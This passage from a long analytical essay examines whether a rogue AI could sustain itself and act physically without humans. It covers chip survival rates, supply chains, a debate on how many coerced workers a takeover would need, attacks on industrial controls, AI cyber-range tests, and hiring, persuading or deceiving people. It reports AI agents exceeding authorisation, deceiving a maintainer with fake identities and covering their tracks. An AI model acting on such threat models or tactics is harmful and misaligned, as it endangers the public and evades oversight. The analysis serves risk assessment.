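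We can't tell from either count how many chips had failed permanently. The newer one includes software bugs, maintenance and system crashes that a reboot could fix. It also includes 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations, which engineers traced to seven servers. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) also found servers that failed repeatedly, which it calls "lemon nodes". Identifying and removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%.

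Automation often handles a fault by taking the machine out of use, and somebody has to repair it later. The supercomputer described in *Aurora* (2025) runs its own diagnostics and some repairs, then issues maintenance tickets when components need replacing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. Without people to do the repairs, even a loose connector could put a server permanently out of action.

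### How many chips would survive

The simplest way to estimate the decline is to assume that each working chip has the same chance of failing in any given year, however old it is. The number left after *t* years is then:

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of chips at the start, e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the failure rate per year. If λ is 0.09, about 64,000 of 100,000 chips still work after five years. λ is hard to choose. The best long-term evidence for its value comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

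The blogger Sean Goedecke points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled cages survived three years, which implies an annual failure rate (λ) of less than 0.02. Even in those cages, six-year survival ranged from above 90% in the lowest positions, where the cold air entered, to a little over 60% in the highest. The 60% figure corresponds to a λ of about 0.08.

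The Llama 3 data give a similar result if we assume that every interruption blamed on a faulty GPU or its main memory destroyed a chip. There were 220 of these interruptions in 54 days, which would mean losing about 9% of the chips per year. (The report's percentage for faulty GPUs is too low for its own count, but using it still gives about 8%.) Many of these chips presumably worked again after a reset, so the true rate of permanent failure was probably lower.

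*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much higher rate of 0.3, based on Titan's GPUs lasting about 2.8 years on average before failing. This looks too pessimistic for the whole fleet. At that rate, over 80% of the GPUs would have failed within six years, but the cleaned Titan data in *SSH-Net* (2026) record first failures for only 22% of 19,319 GPUs (1,127 from a lost connection to the computer and 3,093 from uncorrectable memory errors). Not every GPU was in use for the whole period, so 22% somewhat understates the risk. However, *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links both types of failure to faulty resistors on Titan's circuit boards, a defect other machines may not have.

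IBM's experience may be a better guide for an abandoned data centre, because it includes failures that people would normally repair. A rate of 5% a month equals a λ of about 0.6.

| λ per year | Basis | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Titan's best-cooled GPUs | 98% | 90% | 82% | 35 years |
| 0.09 | Llama 3, counting GPU and memory faults as dead chips | 91% | 64% | 41% | 8 years |
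| 0.3 | GATE's reading of Titan | 74% | 22% | 5% | 2.3 years |
| 0.6 | IBM's highest rate, with no repairs | 55% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.2 years |

The ten-year figures are the least reliable because failures may become more common as equipment wears out. A fire or a coolant leak can also destroy thousands of chips at once. Modern AI chips draw more power than Titan's did. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, has memory errors 3.2 times as often as its predecessor, although an error is not a permanent failure.

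AI chips may last longer than the "three years at the most" that is commonly claimed. Goedecke traced that figure to an anonymous social media post quoting an unnamed Google employee. He cites Google's public claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server, a type that dates from 2020. Both companies have an interest in saying so. But operators often replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so the age at which they discard a chip is a poor guide to when it would break.

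Power would therefore run out long before the chips failed. If the grid shut down after 24 hours, fewer than two chips in every thousand would have failed by then, even at the highest rate in the table. Chip failure becomes the tighter limit only for an AI with a power supply that lasts for years.

### Factories and mines

The supply of chips and raw materials affects whether an AI could grow or replace what it loses, but it has almost no bearing on a disaster that takes a week. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips at its factories in Taiwan. China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. Van de Graaf expects data centres to need more than half a million tonnes of copper a year by 2030.

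Some links in AI's supply chain have only one supplier. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an online atlas published in 2026, identifies the Dutch firm ASML as the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German firm Zeiss as the only source of their optics. Grid equipment is slow to replace. *The Machine Behind AI*, an anonymous supply-chain map, puts the wait for a transformer at 128 to 144 weeks, though its figures need checking against a better source. An AI could keep running for years after all these firms closed, but the number of copies it could run would stop growing once it had made its software as efficient as possible.

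### What a self-sufficient AI would need

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI as one that can grow as well as survive without people, so keeping one data centre running for 20 years would not be enough.

The definition also depends on what people have built. An AI might know how to run every power station on Earth, but if people were still doing the physical maintenance when they died, it might not have time to build the robots it needed to replace them. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition. She expects companies to automate the production stack quickly once AI can do the work, and accepts that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

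Such an AI would have to repair its power plants, buildings and chips to avoid powering down. To expand, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into new chips. It would eventually have to cope with scarce materials, pollution from its own industry and rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the last few human workers are still essential.

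### Tens of millions of workers, or thousands?

In their debate, Cotra and Lee agree that AI now needs a very large number of people to keep it running. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions, and Lee does not dispute this. They disagree about how far automation could reduce the number before it reached zero.

Cotra suggests a middle stage in which millions of robots do most of the physical work and a few thousand people do the rest, as workers in highly automated factories still pick things up and move them. Lee thinks even this would take far more than thousands of people, because someone has to be present at every remote site. If robots can do only 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the last 1%. He is unsure whether the total would be millions of people or hundreds of millions.

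Lee's mine example shows why automating 99% of a job may not remove 99% of the workers. But Lee's example includes the inputs to a whole modern economy, most of which serves people. An AI that didn't need food, cars or hospitals could close many mines, and might accept worse chips to avoid using a material that is hard to obtain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the opposite problem, that the industries that support AI are hard to separate from everything else. Data centres use about 1.5% of electricity, but running a power grid just for them would take a larger share of its staff than that.

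The number of people needed also depends on how long the AI has to keep running. A few hundred grid workers might keep a particular region's data centres running for a week, but replacing the chips in those data centres ten years later could require a worldwide industry. Cotra's guess of tens of millions is for this longer-term kind of task.

She cares about the figure because a smaller workforce would be easier to coerce. If AI needs a million willing workers, a rebellion by some of them could stop it, but if it needs only a few thousand, or a few hundred, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" might be enough to sustain a takeover.

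### Knowledge that manuals leave out

Some of those workers would be hard to replace even with an unlimited supply of labour, because they have tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that manuals do not record. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from producing a particular fault, and an AI that had read every textbook could still lack that knowledge.

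Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on what these workers do, because demand for chips is growing faster than TSMC's capacity. She adds that an AI that learned quickly might not need the training, since it could read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that new factories would be profitable, but suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated and that the remaining workers are there to deal with breakdowns, when tacit knowledge matters most.

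Trial and error also requires a factory that can keep running despite the errors. An AI experimenting while people still ran the industry would have plenty of time. After a catastrophe, it would have to learn on machines that nobody was servicing, with fewer working chips each year. Lee's estimate of decades is as much a guess as Cotra's head count, but the survival estimate suggests how dangerous such a delay could be. After 20 years, about one chip in six would be left at a λ of 0.09, and one in 400 at a λ of 0.3.

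### A map without workers

At the end of the debate, Cotra calls for a detailed map of the AI production stack. She wants to know how many people, machines and power plants sustain an AI population of millions, how many of those people could die without affecting the AIs, and how these numbers change over time. A researcher might begin by working out how much of the physical work at TSMC is already automated.

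Several groups have mapped parts of AI's supply chain. Globaia's atlas is the closest to what Cotra describes, with 109 stages or components, 213 dependencies between them and 394 real sites, from quartz deposits to AI services. It marks 32 chokepoints where one company, country or site controls most of the supply. But its published description doesn't include how many people work at each stage or which of their tasks machines could do. *AI Supply Chains*, a research project presented at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, traces the movement of money, products and staff between organisations. That could reveal a shortage of specialists, but not how many of them a factory could lose and still run. Nobody appears to have published the head count Cotra wants, so the figure of tens of millions of people remains an informed guess.

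### Surviving on salvage

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI would need most of the stack. He asks us to imagine that everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots scavenge another chip and panel, which are used to run a second AI. They then build more robots from salvaged parts, and the robots repair one another.

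Byrnes argues that nothing in this arrangement has to fail within weeks or months. Solar panels can last 30 years. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and he thinks data centres hold hundreds of millions more. An AI that could not replace its chips would also take better care of them than a company does, keeping them cool and free of dust. It could spend decades learning to make new ones, perhaps by a slower and simpler method than ASML's, such as electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons. This method is too slow for mass production today, but an AI with no competitors could compensate by filling enormous warehouses with the machines.

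A critic replied that the grid would fail within days and power stations within weeks or months, so the AI would run out of electricity before it could build anything. Byrnes had included the solar panel to avoid this. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but Byrnes thought a resourceful engineer could get round that with car batteries and wire. The critic then conceded that an AI with independent solar power could slowly and painfully rebuild supply chains. He still maintained that AI systems in general would need months or years to solve the logistics of living without people, and that the first really dangerous ones would probably need more computing power than Byrnes assumed.

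The survival estimate supports Byrnes's view on chips. If an AI could reach 100 million of them, about 250,000 would still work after 20 years even at a λ of 0.3, and chips in storage might last longer than chips in use. Power would be harder to supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, while a 400-watt solar panel might average 70 watts over a year, allowing for nights and clouds. Running one H100 constantly would therefore take about ten panels and a large battery. A server with eight H100s, drawing perhaps 10 kilowatts, would need more than 140 panels. That is feasible for a small population with working robots, but a single panel would support only an AI far more efficient than today's leading models.

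The scenario also begins with everybody dead, so it does not explain how the AI killed them or whether survivors of an incomplete attack would damage its solar panels. But if Byrnes is right, an AI might need only a few robots and a shed full of equipment to outlive humanity. People would be much less likely to notice those preparations than an AI practising chip production in its own factory. The robots would have to be dexterous enough to repair one another from the start, because no human technicians would be left to do it.

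## Find the machines that can already be operated over a network

An AI without a single robot could still operate the motors, valves and switches that people have connected to networks, by sending commands that the equipment accepts. Software opens circuit breakers and starts pumps every day, so AI could do physical damage even though some people dismiss it as "only software". But getting into a power station's network doesn't let an intruder make the station do whatever they like, as others assume.

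### How a command moves a machine

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer in a nearby cabinet, can control a pump that fills a water tank. A sensor measures the water level and sends it to the PLC as an electrical signal. The PLC repeats one short program, often many times a second. It reads its sensors, compares the readings with targets and limits that an engineer has set, and switches its outputs on or off. If the water is too low, an output closes an electrical switch that connects the pump motor to its power supply, and the tank fills.

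Most of the time, operators just watch the readings on a screen, stepping in when they need to change a target or stop a machine. In systems spread over a wide area, such as water networks and power grids, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers readings from many sites and sends the operators' commands back. A circuit breaker in a substation responds to such a command in a fraction of a second. The signal energises a coil, releasing a spring that pulls two contacts apart and cuts the current.

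A controller often cannot tell who sent a command. Many industrial communication standards date from a time when only staff could reach the network, so the equipment responds to an intruder's valid command exactly as it would to an operator's. An AI that exists only as software could therefore cause physical effects by sending valid commands to equipment that drives coils and motors.

### What stands between the network and the process

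An intruder who can switch on a pump may not know what it is for. The controller may hold hundreds of numbered values, one a temperature limit and another a count of operating hours. Changing them at random would probably just stop the plant, because engineers design most plants to stop when something looks wrong. Causing serious damage requires process knowledge, meaning an understanding of how quickly the plant reacts, what other equipment will compensate and which limits matter.

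Experts in computer security often lack this knowledge. The training company SANS Institute helps run Locked Shields, a NATO cyber defence exercise with nearly 70 physical industrial devices. Almost all participants are from the military, and most do not work with industrial control systems in their normal jobs. They have to learn what it means when they can no longer monitor a generator, and how to keep a grid running while an attacker is inside its systems.

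Some protections work without the network. A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes a spring, whatever the control room's screens show. A float switch can cut a pump's power through its own wire. Many motors have a switch on the cabinet that staff can set to "local" so that the motor doesn't respond to remote commands. Hazardous plants usually add a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts everything down if a reading crosses a limit. This system is weaker protection than a relief valve if it is connected to a network.

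Staff can also run a lot of equipment by hand, if they still know how and the manual controls still exist. Sandia National Laboratories (2026), a US government research centre, warns that digital controls in advanced nuclear plants create weaknesses that older analog controls did not have. It adds that operators can make an incident worse by responding wrongly or not at all.

People may give an AI control of networked machines, so it may not have to break in. Barrett and colleagues list power grids, financial systems and nuclear command among the places where people might deliberately install a highly capable AI and then lose control of it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several other countries have already published guidance on installing AI in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).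 It warns that an AI's model of the process can drift away from how the plant behaves, and that safety procedures can be bypassed. An AI installed in a plant would have authorised access and years of the plant's own data, the two things an outside attacker finds hardest to get.

### What human attackers have achieved

Four well-documented attacks show how much physical effect skilled people have had through industrial control systems.

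| Attack | What it affected | How long | How staff recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Probably about 1,000 of some 9,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz | Months, before anyone publicly identified the cause | Replaced the broken machines |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional electricity companies and about 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Sent crews to substations to close breakers by hand |
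| Ukraine, December 2016 | One substation, carrying about a fifth of Kyiv's demand at the time | Just over an hour | Switched to manual control and restored the supply |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | The safety system of a refinery, which shut down twice | Public accounts say little | Restarted after the first shutdown and found the intrusion after the second |

The centrifuge figure is an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, based on international inspectors' reports. Stuxnet, a malicious program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached control computers that had no internet connection, probably on a portable drive. Isolation from the internet was therefore not enough to protect the plant at Natanz. The program changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. But writing it required detailed knowledge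 of the plant, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing despite the attack.

American investigators who interviewed staff at the Ukrainian power companies attacked in 2015 found that the intruders had probably prepared for at least six months. Operators watched their own cursors move as the breakers opened. The companies restored power within hours because the breakers were undamaged and the crews knew how to operate them. But the attackers had also disabled some of the equipment that relayed commands to substations, and two months later the companies were still working with limited automation.

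The 2016 attack was smaller but more automated, with software sending the commands that people had sent the year before. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried and failed to disable protective equipment, so that restoring the power would damage the grid.

The Saudi case is the most worrying of the four because the attackers targeted the system meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas releases. In 2022, American prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute. They alleged that the intrusion twice caused the safety system to shut down the refinery, as it is designed to do when it detects a fault. Nobody was hurt. The intruders probably did not intend the shutdowns, which exposed them.

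None of the four attacks is known to have killed anyone. Well-funded teams with months or years to prepare caused a few hours of blackout and some expensive repairs. This is the best evidence against the idea that a machine can be controlled just because it is connected to a network. It is weaker evidence about the worst that could happen, because the attackers may not have wanted mass casualties, and the people who repaired the damage could rely on the rest of the country still working.

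Process knowledge can also make up for a lack of resources. In 2000, a man with a car, a radio and a laptop used the radio controls on a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. He had worked for the contractor that installed the controls.

Attacks in 2026 have been more frequent. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states within six months, causing floods and loss of pressure. They also disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days, far longer than either Ukrainian blackout. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

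### What AI systems have managed in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests AI models by having them attack these networks. The "Cooling Tower" range includes an industrial control system and takes seven steps to complete. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

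No model could finish the Cooling Tower cyber attack test in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Neither model got far enough for the industrial equipment to stop it, so these failures are not evidence that such equipment is hard for AI to attack.

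A later version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying does not need a high rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

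1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

At a real plant, the first failed attempt might alert the staff and prevent any more. AISI's two ranges carried no such risk because nobody was defending them. They were also small, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. A simulated plant also has only the physical behaviour its designers programmed, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a technician notices that a pump sounds wrong.

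AISI has since tested models against stronger defences, but without any industrial equipment. Its "Zero Energy" range simulates a research company's hardened network and has no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

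The defences were still incomplete, with automated protection running but no security team to respond. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main Windows protections, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result does suggest that office networks, where the spring models got stuck, are becoming a weaker barrier to reaching the machinery.

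In a laboratory in Virginia, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton connected hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, into a network like that of a factory. Help Net Security reports that AI models met all eight of the attack objectives Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. One model found a single SCADA gateway with open connections to 14 devices, through which it could have sent them commands while showing the operators false readings.

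The models had little information to work from. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the study, reports that they were given the limits of the network and some general directions, and mentions no technical documents. The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a weakness or causing a physical effect. Some defences held at first, such as a controller that rejected a stop command and a local setting that blocked a remote attempt to start a motor, but the models often found another way round.

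Booz Allen sells security services, its findings are preliminary, and it has not named the two models it used. The test also moved only one arm in a laboratory, which is far less than wrecking a factory. But it does show where AI made a difference. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, as a skilled engineer could have, but they combined work that used to take several specialists days. An attacker who lacks process knowledge could now get some of it from the AI.

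Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a similar gain in speed in an earlier project. In summer 2025, an American national laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a simulated water-treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, but its researchers had built some of the tools in advance.

Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos asked ten models for plans to attack water and power systems, and judged about 90% of the plans from the three best models workable, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. In a real intrusion in Mexico, attackers used Claude to find a way towards a water utility's controls, but there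 is no evidence that they reached the controls.

### Weapons that need no one to fire them

Some weapons already select and attack targets without a person approving each one. The Phalanx gun on many warships can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew would be too slow. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. Both weapons attack a narrow class of targets that people chose in advance, and both need people to supply them. A Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so sailors have to reload it after roughly 20 seconds of firing.

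No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree on one by 2026, but Russia and the United States have resisted it. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials can authorise systems that work without such approval.

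Governments have made their clearest promises about human control for nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of every step critical to a decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. No inspectors check these political commitments, and a later government could drop them without building anything new.

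Even if governments keep their promises, the person making the decision may depend on a machine for the facts. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the report was real. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. If an AI had filtered the data, written the summary and recommended a response, a person could still have made the final decision, but with much less basis for judging whether to trust the warning.

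A commitment can also weaken while its wording stays the same. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, who said that the Defense Department had halved its operational testing office. She took this as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster, without the rigorous checks that had existed since the 1980s. She may be too pessimistic, since a smaller office could still test the most dangerous systems thoroughly. But with weapons, the AI's dependence on people is partly a matter of policy, so how much it limits the AI depends on which rules apply at the date of the scenario and whether anyone still enforces them.

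### When one failure causes others

An attack on one power plant might do most of its damage elsewhere. Mobile phone masts need electricity and often have only a few hours of battery backup. Grid engineers need working communications to coordinate a restart. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, and repair crews need the fuel. When failures spread from one system to another like this, it is called a cascade. A cascade is especially hard to stop when it forms a loop, as it does here, because restoring power depends on services that need power themselves.

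In March 2025, a fire at a single substation closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. *Artificial intelligence and energy security* (Baxter, 2025), a sponsored article for a British engineering institution, warns that a national blackout lasting more than a few days would disrupt supply chains and hospitals and could lead to social unrest. This is plausible, but the article offers no model or historical case to support it.

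A much larger cascade began in Spain on 28 April 2025. Rising voltage caused power plants to disconnect, which pushed the voltage even higher, and within seconds mainland Spain and Portugal had lost almost all their power. Phones and trains failed too. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Operators prevented a mass-casualty disaster by restarting the grid from hydroelectric plants and connections to neighbouring countries, and nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning.

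A very simple model shows why predictions about cascades are so uncertain. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 20 when R is 0.95. If R is above 1, the failures may multiply until most of the system has failed. A modest error in R can therefore change the predicted outcome from a local fault to a national disaster. Nobody can measure R precisely for a whole country, and it changes during the event as batteries run down and engineers isolate damaged sections.

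More detailed models replace R with maps of power lines, phone masts and roads, but they still need assumptions about which connections matter and how people will respond. A simulated cascade shows only that those assumptions produce one. To show that a cascade would happen in a particular place, researchers would have to include backup supplies and repair crews in the model and test it against past failures there. Past failures may not reveal a further risk described by Sienicki and Sienicki, which is that if many essential institutions come to rely on the same AI model, they could all fail at once without a fault spreading from one to the next.

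A blackout would probably have to last for weeks or months over a very large area to kill millions. An attacker would need to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers, or keep attacking while crews tried to restore the power. If a rogue AI did this, data centres in the blackout area would also lose power once their backup fuel ran out. The AI could survive by running copies in another country.

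## Estimate how far people could act as the AI's hands

If an AI can't use a machine to do a physical task, it could still get a person to do it through payment, persuasion, deception or threats. Real cases often combine these methods, as when someone takes a paid job after being lied to about what it involves, but each method has its own weaknesses.

| Method | Why the person helps | What limits it |
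|---|---|---|
| Pay | They want the money | The AI needs funds, and some way to check that the work was done |
| Persuasion | They come to share the aim, or to care about the AI | The effect fades, and the AI has to reveal something of what it wants |
| Deception | They think the task is something else | The story has to survive questions and checks |
| Coercion | They fear what will happen if they refuse | The AI needs something to threaten them with, and they have a reason to seek help |

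Judging a particular scenario starts with the physical steps that connected machines cannot do. The next questions are how many people each step takes, what those people would see, and how long they would have to stay quiet.

### Paying strangers

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people through software. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job listings from the site's first two weeks. Clients posted 99 of them (33%) through programming interfaces rather than the web page. People can use these interfaces too, so the 33% doesn't measure how many listings AI posted, but some of the timing looks automated. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds.

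The median pay was $25 per worker. One listing asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another client had workers phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address where a program could collect them. The site labelled the client as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through the programming interfaces, so workers could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them.

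Workers were easy to find. The listings drew about 30,000 applications by the lower of the study's two counts. But clients filled very few of the 12,049 places on offer. One table gives 0.8%, while the text implies about 2.4%. One of the researchers applied for a job, did the task and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

The market was still small in May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine job listings that month, all but one on RentAHuman. Nearly half involved physical action. Accounts labelled as agents or bots posted only 72 of the listings, under 20 names, and clients had already cancelled more than half of the 779. Two rival sites were almost empty. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from RentAHuman until researchers have repeated the measurements on other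 sites and at other times.

YeckehZaare mainly studied the proof that clients demand. About 37% of the listings asked for a photograph and 31% for proof of identity. An AI employer has difficulty checking work because it usually sees only what the worker sends, and a worker who wants the money may fake it. The AI could pay two people to check each other, but that adds another person who knows about the job.

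An AI can also manage regular staff. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm with AI managers. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without human help. The shop's manager, an agent called Luna, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs legally employs both and guarantees their pay, so they were trusting the company as well as the AI.

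These cases show that an AI can already find and hire people for ordinary work. Money would not be much of an obstacle for simple errands, since 1,000 jobs at $25 each would cost $25,000. But no one has shown an AI using hired strangers to complete a long project in which each step depends on the one before.

### Persuading people to help

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Participants chatted with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, without being told which. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

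The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than that. Later, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI systems still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

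The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that restriction and about 12 with it. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Relative to the comparison group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

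Persuading someone to give away part of a small bonus is very different from recruiting an accomplice. Giving the money away is legal and private, and takes seconds. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and they were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts.

The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Earlier appeals by the AI and by the human persuaders also had no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would not matter to an AI that needed a favour the same afternoon, but one that needed people's loyalty for months would have to keep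 talking to them. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

Averages are a poor guide to the rare people who are far easier to influence, and a plot might need only a few of them. A lawsuit filed in the United States in March 2026 describes a possible example. According to TIME (2026), it alleges that Jonathan Gavalas drove towards Miami airport with knives and tactical gear because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had told him to intercept and destroy a truck. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that he believed the chatbot was his wife and that he was freeing it. No truck came, but he attempted further errands over the next few days and later killed himself.

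These are the claimants' allegations, not a court's findings. If they are accurate, a chatbot brought one man close to serious violence without any real plan behind its instructions. That is a reason to treat persuasion as a serious danger to individuals, but weak evidence that an AI could organise such people to carry out a plan successfully.

Finding willing helpers would also risk exposure. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help, and an AI asked a million people. It would gain 100 helpers, but 999,900 people would refuse. If one in 1,000 of those told the authorities, they would receive about 1,000 reports. An AI would do better to begin with harmless favours and reveal its purpose only to people who seemed receptive. This would take longer, but fewer people could report it.

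### Deceiving them, and what happens when they check

The best-known case of an AI misleading a worker is now mainly of historical interest. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The test showed that the model could tell a plausible lie, but it didn't show that the model could run the whole operation, because researchers had helped at several steps.

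Three years later, AI systems deceive people with much less help. *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary on daily.dev, reports that Luna didn't tell some job applicants it was an AI when it judged that knowing would put them off. This did little harm because the job was real, but a more dangerous employer would rely on the same kind of omission.

A more serious attempt became known in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a cyber test with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

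In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

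AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. A mistake in some runs also led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, though some broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Still, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

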